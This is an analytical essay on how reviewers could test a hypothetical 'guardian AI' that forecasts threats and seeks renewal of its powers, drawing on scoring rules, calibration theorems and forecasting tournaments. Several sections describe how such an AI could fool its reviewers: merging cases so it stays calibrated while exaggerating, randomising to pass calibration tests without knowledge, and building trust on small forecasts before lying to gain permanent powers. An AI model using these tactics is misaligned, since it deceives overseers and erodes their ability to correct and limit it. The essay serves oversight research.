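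Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe with a chain of this type and adds two cautions. The first is that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. The pandemic warning, for example, leaves out whether the group would have released the pathogen, and its death-toll claim combines spread among people, lethality and the failure of the medical response. If a claim requires five separate things to happen, each needs a probability of about 98% for the whole to reach 90%. The second is that a chain gives only a lower bound on the total risk, because the harm could happen another way, such as through an accidental leak of the pathogen.

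Breaking the death-toll claim into parts can also make some of it checkable. A laboratory could test whether existing vaccines work against the seized pathogen, and the group's messages might show what it intended. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* recommends a similar approach for large policy questions. It quotes Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock's proposal to use clusters of short-range questions as early signs of which of several possible futures is developing. However finely reviewers divide the pandemic warning, some part of it will remain uncheckable because the epidemic was never observed.

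### Scoring the parts that can be checked

The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If p is the stated probability and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score over N forecasts is the average squared error:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. The guardian's three correct sub-forecasts about the laboratory had errors of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, so their score, the average of the squared errors, is 0.0175.

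The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect their best (lowest) score when they report what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, points out that this incentive for honesty disappears if the reward depends on passing a threshold, and renewal of a mandate is a reward of that kind.

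To see why a forecaster scored well or badly, reviewers can sort the forecasts into groups with the same stated probability and split the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the probability stated for each group and the actual frequency of events in that group. Despite the name, lower is better, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores zero. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, so it is high when the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall frequency. It depends only on the events, so it is the same for every forecaster.

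Suppose three forecasters assess the same 100 suspicious laboratories, and inspectors find dangerous material in 30 of them. The steady forecaster gives every laboratory a 30% chance of having the material. The discerning one gives 90% for 20 laboratories, 18 of which have it, and 15% for the other 80, 12 of which do. The alarmist sorts the laboratories into the same two groups but gives 100% for the 20 and 60% for the 80.

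| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Discerning | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Alarmist | 0.164 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.284 |

The steady forecaster is perfectly calibrated but useless to the police, because its forecasts don't indicate which laboratory to search. Anyone who knows the base rate, here the share of suspicious laboratories that hold dangerous material, can match its calibration by repeating that rate for every laboratory. *Calibeating* (2022) gives a starker example, in which it rains every other day. One forecaster says 50% every day, while another says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second has a score of zero, the best possible. Reviewers who check only calibration could therefore renew a guardian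 AI that just repeats the base rate.

The alarmist can tell the laboratories apart as well as the discerning forecaster but scores worse than the steady one, because exaggerating hurts its score more than telling them apart helps. This doesn't take much exaggeration. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, constructs a forecaster who faces six equally common types of event, with true probabilities of 5%, 15% and so on up to 55%. The forecaster gives the right probability for the five less likely types but announces 100% for the most likely. The reliability penalty is then 0.034 and the resolution credit 0.029, so somebody who gave the average of 30% every time would score slightly better. A guardian AI that gave careful probabilities for minor threats but claimed certainty about every grave one would make errors of this kind, and reviewers could detect them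 if they learned how the grave forecasts turned out.

### How many forecasts reviewers need

All these figures assume that the reviewers know the true frequencies, but a short record shows them only roughly. The guardian in the example puts the chance that a named site will be empty at 5%. If the real rate is 10%, its raids hit the wrong place twice as often as it claims. For an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest guardian, reviewers need about 185 searches, but they have only ten. Ten searches would turn up no empty sites 60% of the time if the error rate were 5%, and 35% of the time if it were 10%.

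Ten warnings with three sub-forecasts each still give only 30 results. MacKay compares a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, all around 50%, with one who is always ten percentage points off. The worse forecaster gets the better Brier score 16% of the time over 100 questions and 2% of the time over 400. The same calculation gives 29% for 30 questions. The guardian's 30 results are also weaker evidence than 30 independent ones, because a single bad tip could make all three sub-forecasts about a laboratory wrong.

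Checking for rare errors takes a much longer record. Reviewers could estimate how often the guardian overlooks a dangerous laboratory by inspecting laboratories it had cleared. If they inspect n of them and find no dangerous ones, they can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n. To rule out a rate of 0.1%, they would need to inspect about 3,000 laboratories and find no dangerous ones.

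These numbers are achievable for everyday matters. A guardian AI that monitors thousands of laboratories could make hundreds of small forecasts a week about shipments, staff and test results. Within a year, reviewers could have a good estimate of its accuracy on such forecasts, but not of its accuracy on forecasts of catastrophes.

### Why reviewers should not score only the disasters

After a disaster, people naturally ask who saw it coming. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that this rewards the wrong forecasters. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that a good forecaster could know in advance and a larger part that was pure chance. Their "perfect" forecaster always predicted the knowable part, while their "extremist" added a large constant to it every time. Over all the outcomes, the extremist's mean squared error was about ten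 times higher (6.96 against 0.67), but over only the highest 5% of outcomes it was lower (1.61 against 2.12).

Most extreme outcomes occur when chance pushes the result well above what anybody could have foreseen, so a forecaster who always aims too high will come closest to predicting them. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, because an honest forecaster looks incompetent after a disaster. The effect fades when events are highly predictable, but the catastrophes a guardian AI would deal with are unlikely to be that predictable.

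Experts who don't raise an alarm can be punished severely. After the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people in 2009, an Italian court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. The Supreme Court in Rome acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes how forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate if people check their work only after extreme events. They lose nothing by exaggerating if no such event occurs, and they benefit greatly if one does.

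The earlier result that a single residual failure is strong evidence of a real threat assumed only ten warnings. The evidence is weaker when there are many more. If each warning has a one-in-a-thousand chance of coinciding with an unrelated accident, a guardian that issues a thousand warnings has a 63% chance of at least one such coincidence, which it could then cite as proof of foresight.

Reviewers can avoid the trap by choosing cases according to the forecast, not the outcome. For example, they could take every occasion on which the guardian gave a probability of 90% and count how often the event followed. Lerch and colleagues also describe weighted scoring rules that emphasize extreme outcomes and remain proper. In their simulation, these rules again ranked the perfect forecaster first. Neither method helps with a forecast that can't be checked because the guardian acted on it.

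### Whether the accurate forecasters agree about catastrophe

The best available test of whether short-range accuracy is evidence of accuracy about distant catastrophes is a tournament of human forecasters. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on short-range questions, and 89 experts, most of them specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The participants answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the risk of human extinction by 2100, and tried to persuade one another.

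Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Four months of discussion barely changed either group's estimates.

In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025 with their views of long-run risk. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The more accurate forecasters did not hold noticeably different views of catastrophe, so a reviewer could not use the accuracy scores to decide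 between 3% and 0.38%.

The test was weak, however. It rested on only 38 questions, and these may have measured the wrong skill. According to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Correctly predicting no change does not show that a forecaster can tell when a catastrophe is coming. Members of the public did far worse than the participants, so the scores did reflect some skill, but superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on questions in the experts' own fields.

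The results on AI progress appear to favour the more worried side. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, while experts gave 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. But experts on climate technology also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, and they were less accurate. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the real figure was $7.50. One explanation for both results is that specialists expect their own field to move quickly, which was right for AI and wrong for hydrogen. Forecasting how capable AI will become also differs from forecasting whether it will kill everyone.

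Karger and colleagues report that the participants most convinced of the danger from AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. These participants may have been right, since a danger can be both distant and large. But a forecaster or guardian AI that exaggerated only in forecasts nobody could check would produce the same pattern, and its short-range scores would not reveal the exaggeration.

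Some researchers already assume that skill transfers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for the risk of biological catastrophe, partly because so many participants had a good track record. The paper also cites their effort, incentives and access to experts, but the 2025 comparison weakens only the argument from track records. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) is more cautious. It credits an American intelligence tournament of 2011–2015 with showing that track records can identify unusually good forecasters, but says that whether this extends to long-range questions is an open problem.

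### When a good record should carry over

The disagreement about transfer comes down to how likely reviewers already thought it was that a guardian AI with sound sub-forecasts would exaggerate death tolls. Suppose they start with a 40% chance that the guardian is sound throughout, a 40% chance that it is sound on sub-forecasts but prone to exaggerate death tolls, and a 20% chance that it is unsound on both. A guardian that is sound on sub-forecasts has a 90% chance of a good record on them, and an unsound one has a 10% chance. After a good record, the reviewers' confidence that the guardian is sound throughout rises from 40% to about 49%. However long the record grows, that confidence can never pass 50%, because a guardian that exaggerates only death tolls would do just as well on sub-forecasts, so the relative odds of those two possibilities stay the same.

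Supporters of transfer therefore need a reason to think this selective failure is unlikely, and the best one is a shared model. If the guardian uses one well-tested theory to predict both the laboratory results and the death toll, an error in the theory should show up in the laboratory. Reviewers might then start with 70% for sound throughout, 10% for selective exaggeration and 20% for unsound on both, and the same record would raise the probability of sound throughout from 70% to 85%. This can work well for asteroids. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) explains that astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate the rate of impacts far larger than any they have seen.

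Good habits may also carry over, such as looking for similar past cases and using fine distinctions between probabilities. Jeffrey Friedman, who co-authored a study of geopolitical forecasts, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that forecasters could make such distinctions in almost any context, and that the gains in accuracy were especially large for very rare events. The museum's example is mass atrocities, which are rare in any given country and year. Forecasters can still learn from the many atrocities in history, but they have no comparable history for an engineered pandemic.

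Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is this difference in subject matter. If someone with a superb record of forecasting elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, that record shouldn't make anyone take the prediction more seriously. Forecasting the death toll of an engineered pandemic falls somewhere between the asteroid and alien cases. Biology connects the laboratory results to how the pathogen would spread, but the death toll also depends on how governments and frightened people behave, which a laboratory can't test.

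Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record cannot, in practice, reveal that a forecaster overestimates rare risks. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, and the second does too, except that he never gives a forecast below 1%. If they forecast separate sets of events, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of the better Brier score.

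That conclusion is too strong. The number is so large because the ordinary events mask the rare ones in a single overall score. Reviewers can instead pick out the cases that the second forecaster put at 1% and count how many happened. On average 0.5% would happen, and about 2,600 cases would be enough to detect the difference by the standard used above for the searches. If the true rate were one in a million, 300 cases without an event would be enough to reject 1%. Reviewers can also choose a score that penalizes false alarms more. MacKay describes one for earthquakes, in which a forecaster who gives a 10% chance when the truth is one in a million loses almost a tenth of the usual payment every time. Under the Brier score, the penalty for the same exaggeration is 0.01. Both methods could use rare events that the guardian forecasts but doesn't act on to test whether it generally inflates small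 risks, but they can't test its warnings about the particular catastrophes it acts to prevent.

Attackers, unlike storms, can also adapt to the forecaster. If they learn how the guardian finds laboratories, they will hide theirs differently. The guardian's sub-forecasts cover only the groups it noticed, which may be mostly careless amateurs. A record built on those forecasts would be little evidence of how well the guardian judges skilled groups, which are the most likely to be capable of killing a million people.

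A good record on sub-forecasts should make reviewers fairly confident in the guardian's next sub-forecast. It supports the death-toll estimate only to the extent that the same tested model produced both, and reviewers can't check that unless the guardian lets them inspect the model.

### Finding questions that bear on the distant one

The tournament failed to separate the two camps partly because the worried and the unworried expected the same result on many of its short-range questions. The answers to those questions could not show who was right about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that good short-range proxies for such risks are hard to find.

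Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to find events that are reasonably likely to occur and would substantially change a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), its researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, asking each for such events. The interviews produced 75 precise questions. Eight forecasters with strong track records then estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider extinction if the event did or didn't happen.

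The researchers used those answers to calculate each question's value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their mind. The institute has its own formula, but the Brier score can illustrate the idea. Suppose a reviewer gives the pandemic's death toll a 50% chance, for an expected Brier score of 0.25. A test of whether the pathogen spreads through the air between ferrets is equally likely to be positive or negative. A positive result would raise the 50% to 80% and a negative one would lower it to 20%, and either result would reduce the expected score to 0.16. That reduction of 0.09 is 36% of the most that any question could provide. A forecast of which day a courier will arrive might provide almost nothing, however accurate it was.

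For events due by 2030, the institute's questions were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. But even the best question, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and draw an ineffective response, had only 6.34% of the maximum possible value, compared with 0.28% for the best of the popular questions. These figures measure only how much eight people expected to change their minds, and nobody knows yet whether they will or whether they would be right to.

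One answer exposed a problem that reviewers of a guardian AI would share, which is that a harmful event may prompt people to reduce the danger. The experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if, by 2030, AI systems had done something like freezing assets for over a year, affecting at least 1% of a country's population. A reader of the study objected that such a shock might frighten governments into action and so make extinction less likely. The researchers replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that the result might be specific to that type of event. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute had brought together 22 people in two camps, one of which put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the other at 0.12%. The more worried camp said that a series of escalating disasters would lower its estimate, mostly because people would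 respond.

A visible harm is evidence that the hazard is real, but it also gives people a reason to protect themselves, so it can either raise or lower the forecast. If reviewers ask a guardian AI how a positive ferret test would change the expected death toll, they need to specify the toll with no intervention. Otherwise the guardian could lower its estimate after a positive test because it would now expect to act sooner.

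## Could a protector pass a calibration test and still exaggerate?

A calibration test can expose a guardian AI that exaggerates, because reviewers will notice if only half of its 90% forecasts come true. But a guardian whose powers are up for renewal has a reason to choose its forecasts with the test in mind. It can pass by being right on average about how often events happen, even if it can't predict which ones will, and still overstate the danger in the cases that most affect its renewal.

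### Passing without any knowledge

Suppose the protector forecasts each day whether someone will attempt an attack. Attempts leave traces even when the police stop them, so reviewers can count them and compare the count with the forecasts.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can become calibrated on any sequence of events without knowing anything about what causes them. They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the events to make the forecaster fail. A forecaster who follows a fixed rule can lose this game. For example, if the forecaster is predicting rain, the opponent can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so that forecasts below 50% are always too low and the rest are always too high.

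The forecaster wins if it may choose its forecasts partly at random. The opponent can see everything the forecaster does except the random draw, as Gupta and Ramdas (2022) explain in *Faster online calibration without randomization*. In one simple method, the forecaster keeps a tally for each probability it uses. Suppose it rained on five more of its 40% days than that figure implied, and on five fewer of its 50% days. The forecaster tosses a coin to decide which of the two to announce today. Rain would worsen the 40% tally but improve the 50% tally, and a dry day would do the reverse. The opponent has to pick the weather without knowing which tally it will affect, so it can't reliably make the errors grow.

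In *Calibrated Forecasts*, Hart (2022) gives a short proof that such a strategy must exist. Hart first supposes that the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy. The forecaster can then work out the chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest 10%. Over enough days, these forecasts will be calibrated to within about ten percentage points, so the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy the opponent might use.

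The proof then applies John von Neumann's minimax theorem. In a two-player game with finitely many moves, if a player has a good enough reply to each opposing strategy, then one randomised strategy is good enough against all of them. This step isn't valid in general. Every child has a mother, for example, but nobody is the mother of all children. It is valid here because the players may randomise and because rounding the forecasts and fixing the number of days makes the game finite. According to Hart, several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper on the grounds that the result could not be true.

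Hart also shows that after N³ forecasts, the forecaster can guarantee an expected calibration error of at most 1/N. Guaranteeing an error of at most ten percentage points therefore takes 1,000 forecasts, and five points takes 8,000. The guarantee is almost useless for ten warnings, but a guardian that makes hundreds of small forecasts a week would reach 1,000 within a couple of months.

A more sophisticated test of the same kind would not help. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, considers any rule that uses the forecasts and outcomes to pass or fail a forecaster, and that passes those who report the true probabilities. An ignorant forecaster who knows the rule can randomise their forecasts so that they will probably pass too, whatever happens. The proof again uses a minimax theorem, with truth-telling as the good reply to any known opponent. Shmaya extended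 the result to infinitely long records and to practically any rule a reviewer could write down. Drawing the test at random from a collection does not solve the problem either. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, show that an ignorant forecaster who knows the odds of each test can still arrange to pass.

These broader theorems may be less threatening in practice. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) point out in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* that the theorems prove a cheating strategy exists without showing how to construct it, and that for some tests the computation would be very demanding. For plain calibration, though, *Calibeating* describes some known methods as extremely simple.

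The theorems weaken calibration as evidence of knowledge more than as a check on exaggeration. If attempts occur on 2% of days, a calibrated guardian's forecasts must average about 2%, even if it cannot tell which days are dangerous.

### Tests and contracts that could expose ignorance

Sandroni's theorem assumes that the forecaster reveals one forecast at a time. Olszewski and Sandroni instead require a complete theory before any data arrive. The forecaster must state what probability the theory would give after every possible history, including those that never occur.

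Their test starts from a list of possible sequences of events, chosen so that any opening run of events matches the start of at least one of them. The test marks a zone of similar sequences around each listed one, small enough that the expert's theory gives all the zones together almost no chance. The theory fails if the real events fall in these zones however small the test makes them. A true theory almost never fails, because the low probability it gives the zones is correct. An ignorant expert who picks a theory at random will very likely fail if the real events are close enough to a listed sequence, because they then lie in the failure zones of nearly every theory the expert might have picked.

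No human expert could write out such a theory for a complicated subject. A guardian AI could hand over a frozen copy of its forecasting program, which would produce a probability for any history that reviewers fed into it. But the program could not use a kind of evidence that nobody had thought to include. The test may also fail to expose an ignorant expert. Olszewski and Sandroni show that some sequences of events would do so, but they don't show that those sequences are likely, and they stop short of recommending the test for use.

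Reviewers could instead restrict the theories they will consider. If everyone agrees that the chance of an attempt is the same every day and that the days are independent, the guardian has to state one probability at the start and keep to it. An ignorant guardian can only guess, and a long record will expose most wrong guesses. Sandroni and Shmaya examine the weaker assumption that reordering events does not change their probability. With infinite data, they can construct a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot be confident of passing. With any finite record, however long, no such test exists. Neither assumption suits attackers, who change their methods in response to what the guardian does.

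Another approach is to offer a contract that every expert would accept but a forecaster without expertise would refuse. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, show that this is impossible if expertise means already knowing more about the probabilities, but that such a contract can be designed if expertise means being able to learn more after signing.

In their contract, the forecaster receives a payment, names the outcome it considers least likely, and pays a penalty if that outcome occurs. Their example has two possible outcomes and two theories, and each theory gives a different outcome a 75% chance. An expert, unlike a charlatan, can run a study that points to the right theory 75% of the time. An expert who begins undecided between the theories has a 37.5% chance of paying the penalty after running the study, compared with 50% without it.

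Suppose the payment is 45, the penalty is 100 and the study costs 5. The expert faces an expected penalty of 37.5, so expects to gain 45 − 37.5 − 5 = 2.5 and accepts. An undecided charlatan expects to lose 5 and refuses. But a charlatan who is sure of one theory expects to pay the penalty only a quarter of the time, so expects to gain 20 and accepts. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that any contract every expert would accept will also be accepted by charlatans with certain beliefs.

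Such a contract might therefore deter a guardian that knows it is bluffing, but not one that sincerely misreads its data. The contract also needs a payment and a penalty that the guardian cares about, an outcome that everyone can observe, and an upper limit on the cost of the expert's research.

### Steering decisions with calibrated forecasts

A protector that knows the true risks can mislead people more than an ignorant one can. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) models an expert who knows the true probabilities and has a stake in the decisions based on the expert's forecasts. The decision-maker accepts the forecasts as stated as long as they pass a calibration test, and the penalty for failing is high enough that the expert wants to keep passing.

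Suppose reviewers renew the guardian's powers each month that it puts the chance of an attempted attack at 30% or more. The true chance is 10% in half of the months and 50% in the other half, and the guardian knows which months are which. If it reports honestly, it wins renewal half of the time. If it announces 30% every month, attempts follow in (10% + 50%) / 2 = 30% of months, so it is perfectly calibrated and wins renewal every time. Its forecast is then three times the true risk in the safer months, and it also understates the risk in the dangerous months, when people most need a warning.

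Jain and Perchet prove that, when risks follow a stable long-run pattern, this kind of merging is all that calibration allows. The expert can combine cases with different risks and announce their average. It cannot raise the overall average or regularly announce a figure outside the range of the true risks. How much the guardian can gain therefore depends on the reviewers' threshold:

| Forecast needed for renewal | Months with powers if the guardian is honest | Most months it can win while calibrated |
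|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 100% |
| 40% | 50% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 0% | 0% |

At a threshold of 40%, the guardian announces a 40% risk in all the dangerous months and a third of the safer ones, and admits to a 10% risk in the rest. A threshold of 50% removes the gain from exaggerating, but reviewers would have to know the true risks to choose it. With any higher threshold, the guardian would lose its powers in the dangerous months too.

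The same merging can hide exaggeration about grave threats. Suppose the guardian makes 1,000 forecasts and gives each a probability of 90%. 900 are routine forecasts about shipments, and 95% of them come true. The other 100 are claims that a site holds weapons, and 45% of them come true. In total, 855 + 45 = 900 forecasts come true, which matches the stated 90%, even though the guardian gave the weapons claims twice the probability they deserved.

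Reviewers can catch this by choosing the subjects themselves and checking calibration separately for each. Each check then has a smaller sample, since only 100 of the 1,000 forecasts are about weapons. An ignorant guardian could in principle still pass, but only by getting the average rate right for every subject, so it would not be exaggerating about weapons as a whole.

Reviewers may not do better by dropping the test and learning from results instead. Jain and Perchet consider a decision-maker who responds to each forecast with whatever action has worked best after that forecast in the past. The expert can do at least as well against this decision-maker as under the calibration test, and sometimes better. In one example, the expert uses two forecasts honestly for the first half of the relationship and then swaps their meanings. The decision-maker is slow to notice because it averages over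 the whole past, so the expert's average payoff rises from 2 to about 2.5.

### Scores and rival forecasters

Unlike a calibration test, the Brier score penalises the merging. An honest guardian in the monthly example would score 0.17 on average, while one that always announced 30% would score 0.21. A reward tied to the score would prevent the merging only if the guardian valued the reward more than the extra months of power.

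Reviewers who saw only the score of 0.21 could not tell that 0.17 was achievable, because an honest forecaster would also score 0.21 if the true risk were 30% every month. A pass mark of 0.20 would fail the guardian that merges its forecasts, but it would also fail an honest expert whose subject is less predictable. The only reason Sandroni's theorem does not apply to such a pass mark is that truthful forecasters are no longer guaranteed to pass.

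*Calibeating* proves that reviewers can also correct miscalibrated forecasts. They replace each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same figure. If attempts followed 40% of the guardian's past 70% forecasts, reviewers treat its next 70% forecast as 40%. In the long run, this removes the part of the Brier score that comes from miscalibration, even if an adversary chooses the events. The correction undoes consistent exaggeration in forecasts that reviewers can check, but it cannot separate months that the guardian has merged.

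Comparing a guardian's forecasts with a second forecaster's can reveal exaggeration. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) describes cross-calibration, a test by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart that groups occasions by the combination of forecasts the experts gave. Suppose a rival honestly announces 10% in the safer months and 50% in the dangerous ones. Reviewers find attempts in only 10% of the months when the guardian announced 30% and the rival 10%, so the guardian fails the test while the rival passes. Feinberg and Stewart proved that a truthful expert who knows the real probabilities will pass whatever the others do.

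Cross-calibration takes much more data, because two forecasters who each use ten different probabilities produce 100 combinations. It also requires a rival with its own information, because a rival that gets its data from the guardian may group the same months together, and then the test will not reveal a problem. Cross-calibration also doesn't rank the two forecasters if both pass or both fail, as Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017) note in *On comparison of expert*.

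In their 2019 paper, Kavaler and Smorodinsky propose a ranking that needs no grouping. Let f be the probability that the guardian's forecasts gave to the whole sequence of events that occurred, which is the product of the probabilities it gave to each month's outcome. Let g be the same figure for the rival. Then:

Guardian's rank = f / (f + g)

This rank and the rival's add up to one. In the monthly example, the honest rival's rank would typically reach 99% after about 45 forecasts, which would take nearly four years at one a month or less than a year at one a week.

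A high rank shows only that one forecaster is less wrong than the other. If the true chance of rain is 50% and the forecasters announce 60% and 10%, the one who announced 60% will rank higher. The ranking is still useful to reviewers, because if they dismiss their only forecaster, they must rely on their own untested beliefs.

### Spending trust earned on small matters

A forecaster may also behave differently when more is at stake. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) examines when a person should trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser may be a friend, who wants the same results as the listener, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The listener makes a series of decisions, some much more important than others. For each one, the adviser knows a fact the listener needs and can report it truthfully or lie. After deciding, the listener learns whether the advice was true.

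A friend tells the truth. An enemy that lies gains once and loses its credibility, so it weighs that gain against the benefit of being believed later. Its best strategy is therefore to act like a friend while the stakes are low and lie when a decision is important enough. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how agencies manage secret intelligence sources, note that in models of this kind a period of trust-building typically comes before the exploitation.

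Suppose a lie about a shipment is worth 1 to an enemy guardian, while a lie that wins it permanent powers is worth 1,000. If it expects to be able to ask for permanent powers one day, it will be as honest about every shipment as a friendly guardian, to keep reviewers' trust. Reviewers who start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the guardian is an enemy should still think so after a thousand honest shipment forecasts, because both types would have produced the same record. Honesty is evidence of good motives only when an enemy would have gained, on balance, by lying.

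The record still has value because it gave the reviewers a thousand accurate forecasts. Sobel uses this kind of benefit to explain why people enter long relationships without binding contracts. The argument also applies only to a deliberate and patient deceiver. A guardian that sincerely misjudges threats doesn't save its errors for important occasions, so a long record of small forecasts can still reveal its mistakes on similar questions.

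One remedy is to weight each forecast by how much the protector would have gained by lying. This again shrinks the effective sample. If a record has 1,000 forecasts with a weight of 1 and ten with a weight of 100, the weighted average is only about as precise as an ordinary average of 40 forecasts. The high-stakes forecasts must also have answers that reviewers can check, which rules out forecasts of death tolls.

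Reviewers can also choose the questions and conceal which answers will affect a major decision. A dishonest protector that can't tell which answers matter has to risk exposure for a lie that may gain it nothing. This works only if the protector can't guess the stakes, which is hard to ensure when the question is whether somebody is building a bomb.

The order of the stakes matters too. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies a related model with the roles reversed, in which the recipient of the advice may have a hidden bias. When the possible conflict of interest is large, the best arrangement for both sides starts with small stakes and raises them over time. A biased recipient then has a reason to behave well in each round, because behaving badly would sacrifice something larger later. The greater the possible conflict, the smaller the first stakes and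 the faster they grow.

If the same logic holds for a guardian AI, reviewers could keep an enemy honest for longer by extending its powers in steps, with a review before each one. The incentive to be honest disappears at the last step, when the guardian has nothing more to gain from being trusted. A request for permanent powers is such a step, so even a long record of honesty under review is weak evidence that a guardian requesting them is telling the truth.

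## Can a forecast of what happens without protection be scored?

The usual tests of a forecaster assume that announcing a forecast does not affect the event, just as a weather report does not affect whether it rains. But a guardian AI's warning prompts action meant to prevent the threat, so reviewers compare the warning with an outcome it helped produce.

### When no single probability is correct

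Suppose an attack has a 40% chance of causing harm if nobody protects against it and a 1% chance if the guardian does. The guardian must protect whenever it puts the risk above 10%. If it announces a figure above 10%, it protects and the risk is only 1%, so the figure is too high. If it announces 10% or less, it doesn't protect and the risk is 40%, so the figure is too low. The guardian therefore can't announce a correct figure.

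Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, define a correct forecast in such cases as one that matches the outcome it brings about:

f = P(harm | do(f))

Here f is the announced probability, and "do(f)" means that somebody announces it. A forecast that satisfies the equation is a fixed point. Their example of a problem with no fixed point is a simplified Covid-19 epidemic. Officials impose social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of a surge in infections above 50%. Distancing always prevents the surge, which otherwise always comes. No announced probability can therefore be correct, because the surge never follows a forecast above 50% and always follows a lower one, a problem called the "prophet's dilemma".

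*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces this question to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public forecasts can defeat themselves. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, used fixed-point theorems from topology to prove that a correct public forecast can exist. Such theorems require people to respond gradually to the forecast, with no sudden switch at a threshold. For example, if the chance of protection equalled the announced probability f, the risk would be 0.4 − 0.39f, which equals f at about 29%. A guardian that announced 29% would be right, but that figure combines the risk with protection and the risk without it, and reviewers want to know each of them.

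### Accurate forecasts that are no use

Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts, even when people's behaviour switches suddenly in response, and often about as easily as if the forecasts had no influence. As in Foster and Vohra's result, the forecaster may have to randomise. With the 10% threshold, the guardian could announce exactly 10% on 23% of occasions and slightly more than 10% on the rest. Harm would follow 40% of the time in the first group, where nobody protects, and 1% of the time in the second, or about 10% overall. The guardian would appear perfectly calibrated on a test that groups nearly equal forecasts together, although it had left people exposed to a 40% risk on almost a quarter of occasions.

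Perdomo gives an example in which calibration leads to the worst possible accuracy. An event's probability is always one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who randomises between 50% and very slightly more is calibrated, but has a Brier score of about 0.25 and explains none of the variation in outcomes. Forecasting either 0%, which makes the event almost impossible, or 100%, which makes it almost certain, would improve the Brier score to 0.01. A forecaster who cared only about accuracy would therefore be indifferent between preventing a disaster and causing one.

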